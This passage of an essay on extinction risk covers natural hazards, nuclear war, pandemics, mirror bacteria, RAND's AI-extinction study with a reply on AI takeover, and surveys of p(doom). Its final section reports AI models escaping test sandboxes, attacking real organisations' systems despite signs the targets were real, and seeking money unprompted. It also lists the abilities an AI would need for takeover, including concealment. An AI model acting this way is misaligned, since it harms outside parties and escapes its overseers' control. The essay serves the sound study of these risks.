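Some natural dangers have also changed. A disease that would once have killed the people of a single region could now spread around the world through modern travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The natural limit still helps with such cases, because anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year has to explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times if the tightest limit is right.

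ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a similar caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who points out that the estimate ignores how old dangers might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. A volcanic winter that hunter-gatherers survived might now bring down power grids and food supplies that billions of people depend on. This is a good reason to expect more deaths, but it isn't clearly a reason to expect extinction, because there are far more people now than 74,000 years ago and they live in more places.

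### Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

For each of these three dangers, researchers can describe how billions might die much more easily than how everyone might.

Researchers who model nuclear war disagree about how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues, who modelled soot in 2019, expected less of it to form and spread, and therefore a milder effect on the climate. If Xia's larger estimate is right, around three billion people would still be alive, and extinction would require something else to kill them.

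Others have tried to estimate the risk from the history of war by fitting a curve to the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year and extending it to 100%. The result depends heavily on the curve. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, some curves give a risk of around 5%, which the author rejects as far too high. Others, fitted only to the deadliest years, make extinction astronomically unlikely. The author trusts the second group more because the deadliest years most resemble an extinction. But even in those years, the share of people who died was far below 100%. Curves fitted to past wars also can't account for a nuclear winter, since no war has caused one.

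Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The worst human case may be the epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas, which by one estimate killed 90% of the indigenous population. To cause human extinction, a natural pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how this could happen.

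Estimates for engineered germs vary much more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that the chance of a biological weapon being the main cause of human extinction was "extremely low", though they didn't rule it out. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse over the coming century. The two judgements are less contradictory than they look, because Ord's figure covers more than extinction. Still, critics have called it too high, and no experiment or historical series could settle the matter.

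The motive to kill everyone is also rare. The best-known modern group to have wanted something close to extinction is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks in the 1990s. It wanted to kill everyone except its several thousand members. Even if it had succeeded, it would have left about as many people alive as some researchers think humanity needs to recover.

In 2019 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cited a rough suggestion from 2009 that there was a 1% chance of human activity warming the planet by 20 °C, enough to make most of it uninhabitable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C. At the top of that range, 20 °C of warming would take five doublings, or 32 times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide.

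That sum leaves out tipping points, at which warming starts to feed itself. One model predicts that if carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, nearly five times the pre-industrial level, certain low clouds would break up and add another 8 °C of warming, though the modellers stress how uncertain this is. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored" and that warming could worsen other threats. Both views can be right, since few researchers have studied those cases closely.

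Combinations of disasters are harder to dismiss as a cause of extinction than any single disaster. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs struck a world that huge volcanic eruptions had already strained, and the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period involved warming, acid oceans and a loss of oxygen. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers total extinction "a very high bar" even for several of today's threats combined. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a sequence of disasters, because each one changes the chances of the next.

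### Mirror bacteria, a pathway that researchers overlooked

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, a danger that most lists of existential risks had left out. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from the left-handed form of their components and its DNA from the right-handed form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It can't evolve from existing life, because evolution would have to flip every molecule at once, but scientists might one day build one.

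Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to recognise or fight mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought it very unlikely that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops would be enough to stop this.

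Most of the scientists had been sceptical when they began. Some had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A few people had raised the danger earlier, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly. ÓhÉigeartaigh submitted the review of extinction risks in January 2024, eleven months before the warning, and revised it at the end of December. The published version includes mirror bacteria. It could not have drawn on the scientists' analysis if it had come out a year earlier.

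Mirror bacteria remain hypothetical. Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to make them was at least a decade away, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts expect it within the next few decades. In *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the verdict in the title. However, the warning rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on what biologists know about immunity, because no one has tested a living mirror bacterium and no one can do so safely. The warning is also not a prediction of extinction. An infection lethal to many species could destroy most agriculture and kill billions of people while others survived in sealed or isolated places.

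Specialists in existential risk had been listing dangers for more than twenty years, but most of their lists left out this potentially enormous one, even while some laboratories were working towards it. A catastrophe would also not require malice, since a single laboratory accident might be enough. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

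### RAND's search for a way AI could kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead researcher, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario.

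They examined three routes.

| Route | What RAND concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | Explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors |
| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | A vast industrial effort would have to stay hidden |

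The nuclear finding is the firmest. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all its usable farmland. Vermeer adds that even if an AI system could launch all of them, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A more intelligent attacker would face the same limits unless it built more warheads, and people would have time to notice that. The asteroid comparison is not decisive, because nobody knows exactly how much ash humanity could survive.

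Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99995%. But survivors would also need to find one another. If one person in 10,000 lived, a city of a million would have 100 survivors, with no power, hospitals or food deliveries. Counting only the initial survivors therefore makes recovery look more likely than it is, and RAND's team noted that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

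The third route came closest to overturning the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming, even if AI sped it up, would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But enough of some much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental, since people could do the same without it.

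Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed on any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

In their view, an AI system that lacked any one of these four abilities would fail. The last is the least obvious. Today's AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so one that killed most people too early would soon stop running and be unable to kill the survivors. But Vermeer writes in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

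The first item needs a qualification, because RAND's finding that extinction would not happen by accident applies only to the three routes it studied. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI system might cover the planet in factories and make it uninhabitable without having extinction as a goal. Mirror bacteria, which Vermeer's article doesn't mention, could also cause extinction without anyone wanting it.

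The wording of the hypothesis also made it hard to refute. Scenarios about future technology are almost never conclusive, so a team could find several worrying ones and still keep the hypothesis. The results are more alarming than the hypothesis suggests, because RAND dismissed only one of the three routes. It could not rule out another and called the third a real threat.

### The reply that an AI system need not hurry

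The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a critical response the following month. It objected first that RAND gave no reason why a far more intelligent system would confine itself to nuclear weapons, germs and greenhouse gases, and that three human researchers can't list everything such a system might think of. Mirror bacteria strengthen this objection, since human experts didn't properly analyse that danger until 2024.

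The Observatory's main argument is that an AI system would take control before killing everyone. RAND instead imagined a system that has to kill everyone while people still run the world and can fight back. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population, because people surrender once resistance looks hopeless. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million. The country then surrendered. Once an AI system had control, the Observatory argues, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone and use any method it chose.

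The Dutch case supports part of this. After the surrender, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, more than 100,000 people and far more than the bombing had killed. Control of the country made killing on that scale possible. But a large army had already invaded before Rotterdam was bombed, so the bombing alone didn't win the war. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI system would need control over the whole world, with no allies left outside to intervene.

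An AI system that could act slowly would avoid several of the obstacles that RAND found. If it had a 1% chance each year of eliminating the last isolated communities, its chance of succeeding within 500 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. It would also have time to build the machines it needed to run without people. In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, lasting control by a hostile system would raise the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone to nearly one.

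But the calculation assumes that the system has a lasting goal of killing everyone. People would pose little threat to a system with complete control and no deadline, so Greenblatt's argument that it might give up very little to spare them would apply. The Observatory says only that extinction could follow "if desired". The calculation also assumes that the survivors never regain any power. Over 500 years, a 1% yearly chance of a successful revolt would matter just as much as a 1% yearly chance of extermination.

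RAND's method is good at measuring what a given weapon can do. Its nuclear result holds whether the attacker is human or AI, as long as arsenals stay roughly as they are. But the method can't show that extinction by AI is very hard in general, because a system that had already taken over would face few of the obstacles RAND counted. The Observatory's argument supports the claim that if an AI system gained permanent control and aimed to eliminate humanity, it could probably do so. That seems right, but it isn't evidence that a takeover is likely.

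The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both examine what AI systems could do and leave aside whether their makers could align them. Neither considers a nuclear war acceptable just because some people would survive it, and the Observatory points out that RAND took seriously some of the ways AI might contribute to one. They disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over an uncertain danger, because people want its benefits, and recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research. These measures would help against RAND's three routes to extinction, with or without AI, but would do less against a system that first took control by other means.

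### How much a search for routes can prove

If researchers look for a route to extinction and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a route if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists. If a study with a 90% chance of detecting such a route finds none, their estimate should fall to about 9%. If the study had only a 10% chance of detecting it, their estimate should fall only to about 47%. RAND's work on existing nuclear weapons is closer to the first case, because the warheads and the land area are known. A search for everything a superintelligence might invent is closer to the second, or even less likely to find a route that exists.

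A detailed scenario can mislead in the opposite direction. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding an eleventh step might make it easier to picture but would also make it less likely. The total probability of extinction could still be higher than that of any one scenario, since there may be many others that nobody has written.

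Some scenarios test how people would respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a fictional robot insurgency. Vermeer also worked on these exercises. The participants wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand disruption, and a detailed plan made before any crisis. A government could act on all three without first deciding how likely an insurgency is, because the same preparations would help against an ordinary cyberattack.

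## What surveys and forecasts say about each pathway

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, whether one author's best guess or the combined answers of thousands of people.

### AI compared with nuclear war and engineered germs

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his best guess at the chance that each source would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

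| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose aims conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All sources, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of the total. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and errors of that size could put engineered pandemics above AI. He said in a later talk that the risk from climate change looked lower than it had in 2020, and the risk from nuclear war higher. His figures for AI (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics both cover more than extinction.

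The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from many people. About half were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions about politics and economics. The rest were mostly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Over several months, participants made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

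The organisers defined extinction loosely, as a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for engineered germs come from the separate survey.

| Source | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts in the field | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts in the field |
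|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered germs | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |

After months of discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. But the groups nearly agreed on how that chance compares with the chance of extinction by nuclear war. The superforecasters thought extinction by AI was about 5.1 times as likely, and the experts' medians give a ratio of about 5.5.

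The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. They apparently expected a nuclear war to leave many survivors and were less sure that an AI catastrophe would. Dividing their extinction figure by their catastrophe figure estimates the chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone, which is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. The experts' figures give 25% and 7%. These estimates are rough because the median forecaster may differ between the two questions. At least for the superforecasters, most of AI's lead as a cause of extinction comes from this chance, which is the last factor, *e*, in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms.

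The tournament gives only limited support to the suspicion that AI experts exaggerate the importance of their own subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nuclear and biological experts gave a median forecast of 2% for extinction by AI, not far below the AI experts' 3%. The 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. These medians are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%. Individual forecasts varied far more. Even leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%.

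Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, converts the tournament's medians into yearly risks by assuming a constant risk over 75 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. Even the superforecasters' figure is more than four times the 1 in 87,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered a probable upper limit for all natural causes. A group can therefore think extinction by AI very unlikely and still consider it much more likely than extinction by asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases combined.

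### What happens when the question changes

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers who publish in leading journals and conferences. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Nearly all of them answered a general question about how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would be. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly all also answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

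| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that people's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The chance that the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

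The second question describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability can't be higher. Yet its median answer was twice as high. The difference in the last column is only four percentage points, which could be chance with 1,321 answers to the first question and 661 to the second. The medians differ so much partly because people tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%. When nearly half of a group gives at least 10%, a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next.

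AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 survey, the newest in the series. According to Globaia, the median doubled to 10%. If that figure comes from the first wording, researchers' views may have changed only slightly. In 2023, 47% of respondents to that wording gave at least 10%, so the median would double if slightly more than three in a hundred moved from 5% to 10%.

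*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first wording, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean for the question about "extremely bad" effects was only 9%, which is surprising because respondents had to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. The format may explain the difference, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and leaving room for the other four may have lowered their estimate of the worst.

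Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, almost 70 years later, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. If expert forecasts of a comparatively well-defined event can move by almost 70 years depending on how the question is asked, a forecast of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" deserves at least as much caution.

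None of the four questions is about extinction alone. Someone who expects AI systems to take power and keep humanity comfortable forever could answer 90% to the first question and still put extinction at 1%. Headlines that present the 5% as the chance of AI "wiping out humanity" therefore misstate what respondents were estimating.

### Which route researchers expect

In August 2020, another survey went to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 responded. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then gave the probability that it had happened through each of five scenarios or "other".

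- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI system rapidly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking systems:** many AI systems acquire a drive for influence in training and eventually take it from people.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
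- **War:** people fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without advances in AI.
- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe in some other way.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) The five medians were similar even though respondents held strong and conflicting views about which scenarios were likely. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

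The high figure for "other" matters because researchers had barely described most of the scenarios that respondents had in mind. Superintelligence had received by far the most attention, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field. They might have come to doubt it, or learned about other scenarios that could happen first.

Six years later, Kauk gave the first wording from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options taken from Hendrycks and colleagues. They chose loss of control over AI, which the prompt called "rogue AI", in 88% of answers, an AI race in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

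Much of the contrast between the AI systems' apparent near-certainty and the human researchers' disagreement comes from how Kauk asked the question. The prompt told the models to choose exactly one cause. A model might consider rogue AI 40% likely, an AI race 30%, malicious use 20% and organisational failure 10%. If it always chooses the cause it considers most likely, it will answer rogue AI every time, and the results won't show the 60% it assigned to the other causes.

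The same procedure could have made the 2020 researchers look much more united. Three of their scenarios involve misaligned AI systems: superintelligence, influence-seeking systems, and systems with easy-to-measure goals. The median respondent gave them a combined 50%. Someone who put 50% on misaligned systems and divided the rest between war, misuse and other causes would have had to name rogue AI if given Kauk's options. Misuse got almost none of the models' answers, but a route can have a considerable chance of causing the catastrophe without being anyone's first choice, and the median for misuse in 2020 was at least 10%.

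The 241 language models' estimates are also not independent. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which may include the results of earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect human writing and the companies' alignment training. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. This might reflect greater ability, different training, or better recall of text written by worried researchers.

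Questions about concern give a different ranking again. In the 2023 survey, 86% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about deepfakes and other false information, the highest share for any scenario. The share was 73% both for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. In a ranking by extreme concern alone, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its makers had set its goals badly came seventh of eleven scenarios, and gradual loss of influence to AI systems with the wrong goals came tenth. Grace and colleagues point out that their data can't show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely, because they thought it terrible, or both.

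The researchers also estimated how likely it was that at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power, which is one of the premises behind an AI takeover, was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance".

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reports on a survey of 272 experts, who each chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the same period. But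 "catastrophe" in this survey could mean a million deaths, which is about one person in 8,000, or 100 billion dollars in losses. These figures can't be added to or compared with the tournament's.

Some recent surveys have found growing concern about people using AI to seize power. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, whose most frequent concerns were the concentration of power and rapid AI progress behind closed doors. Twenty of the 25 also considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Such automation could speed up both a human coup and an AI takeover, so this finding doesn't single out either pathway.

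The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees in February whether each area needed more or fewer resources. Of the 59 attendees whose answers the organisers could publish, 43 wanted more work on human takeovers using AI. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), this area averaged +0.78, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

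This doesn't show that the attendees thought a human coup was more likely, because someone might believe that misaligned AI is the greater danger but already has enough researchers working on it. Attendees who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned towards less. Some may also have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have wanted more money for every area.

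### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

The same summit attendees put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so their answers also cover nuclear war, engineered germs and all other causes. Respondents' comments show that they didn't all interpret the outcome the same way. One put extinction itself below 10% and attributed most of the remaining risk to disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people as they exist today were no longer around.

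The period a forecast covers matters as much as the outcome it covers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

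Hubinger's and Williams's estimates can be converted to annual risks by assuming that the risk is the same every year, but Irving's can't. Ten per cent in ten years is about 1% a year, because 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.9, and 70% in three years is about 33% a year, because 0.67³ ≈ 0.3. Williams's annual figure is more than 30 times the lowest one compatible with Hubinger's answer, compared with seven times before the conversion. If Hubinger's 1% a year continued until 2100, the total would be about 54%, so a person with the same beliefs could report a p(doom) of 10% or 54%, depending on the period covered.

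The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful. If a takeover is most likely soon after companies first build systems able to carry one out, the risk might be high for a few years and low afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats much of the danger as coming from each advance in AI capability, however long the advance takes, so a slower pace would spread that part of the risk over more years without removing it. The paper uses a 75% estimate for irreversible loss of control during a period of full-speed AI development, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This is not an estimate of extinction or a prediction that such a period will happen.

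Getting an overall risk from a conditional estimate such as Williams's also requires a probability for the condition. Suppose someone accepts his 70% if nobody restrains AI development, but thinks there is a 50% chance of effective restraint, which would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. Quoting the 70% without the condition would make this person sound far more pessimistic than they are. Conditional questions are still useful when forecasters estimate the same risk under different conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters considered several kinds of harm under specific scenarios for AI progress, which helps show how much of the risk they attribute to rapid progress.

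News reports often don't specify which outcome a warning is about. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but the quotation refers to loss of control. Christiano's earlier guesses treated these outcomes differently, giving an AI takeover twice the probability of most people dying because of one.

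To be usable, an estimate must specify at least the outcome, the period, any conditions, and which causes count. The well-known extreme estimates usually omit most of these details. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Agreeing on a definition is unlikely to reconcile these two views, but many of the smaller disagreements between published figures could disappear if people answered the same question.

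### Who answers, and how they might be wrong

The summit's 25% and the superforecasters' figures come from groups with very different reasons for taking part. People who build their careers around existential risk have usually concluded that it is high, while few who think it negligible go to summits about it. One commenter on the results complained that the attendees' reading list promoted work on human takeovers, which then received the strongest support. The organisers replied that many people had probably formed their views earlier and answered before reading it.

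The large surveys of AI researchers have less of this problem, but only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because he thought the framing of the questions promoted the view that AI is an existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates would be too high.

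AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation didn't mention extinction, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few left in protest when the subject came up. Only about 10% reported a particular interest in the effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.

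That last result is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the 5% figure. It also means that part of the evidence for the figure comes from people who had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their expertise in building AI doesn't obviously help them judge whether a government could stop a rogue system or whether a takeover would leave survivors. The *FAQ* describes the forecasts as rough estimates and recommends responding to them with more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

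A larger survey isn't necessarily more representative. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether their opinions matched the extreme promises and threats that dominate public debate. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, though it is commenting on a rival's work.

People may also find small probabilities hard to express. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is barely possible might write 1% or 5% because it feels small, even though they would reject odds of 1 in 20 if they thought about them. Superforecasters have more practice distinguishing small probabilities, which could explain part of the gap between their estimates and the researchers', though that practice doesn't show whose estimates are right.

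Published figures can then influence later answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A researcher who has read that colleagues say 5% or 10% may start from those numbers, so later surveys may agree partly because earlier ones are well known. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 people, one participant suggested that people might give lower estimates when their names are attached and that knowing who ran the survey might have influenced respondents. These effects could push estimates in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their size for forecasts of extinction.

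Ordinary forecasters can correct such errors by checking their past forecasts. For example, a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way. Humanity's survival until 2100 would be consistent with a forecast of either 0.38% or 25%, and if humanity didn't survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

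The Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that, by 2025, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall and both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Progress has also been fast relative to more recent forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was about three and a half hours for both experts and superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a new model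 had reached three hours and six minutes.

These misses make it harder to dismiss extinction by AI on the grounds that dangerous systems are very far away. But the superforecasters' 0.38% also depends on whether powerful systems would seek control, whether people could stop them, and whether they would kill everyone, so the misses don't show how much too low that figure is, if at all. When the institute checked, forecasters who had been more accurate about the near future were not systematically more or less worried about extinction.

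## What tests and incidents with AI systems show about each pathway

By late 2026, tests and incidents had provided evidence about several pathways, nearly all of it about their early steps.

### Loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that current AI systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also warned that models could more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after a model's release.

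That summer, AI systems broke into real organisations' computers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

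OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs of its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task in each test was to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The three versions of Claude involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

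| Version of Claude | What it concluded in its written reasoning | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, the oldest | The target was real, though in two of four runs it decided that the target must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Published the software, which ran on 15 real systems |
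| An unreleased research model | The target was real | Stopped |

One of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking it was in a simulation was that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

The Mythos 5 run also contains a small example of instrumental convergence. To publish the software, the model needed an account, which required an email address. Its first attempts to get an address required a phone number, so it tried to obtain money to pay for one, though nobody had told it to seek money. It stopped seeking money once it found a free email provider, whereas a system attempting a takeover would have to keep gathering resources well beyond what one exercise requires.

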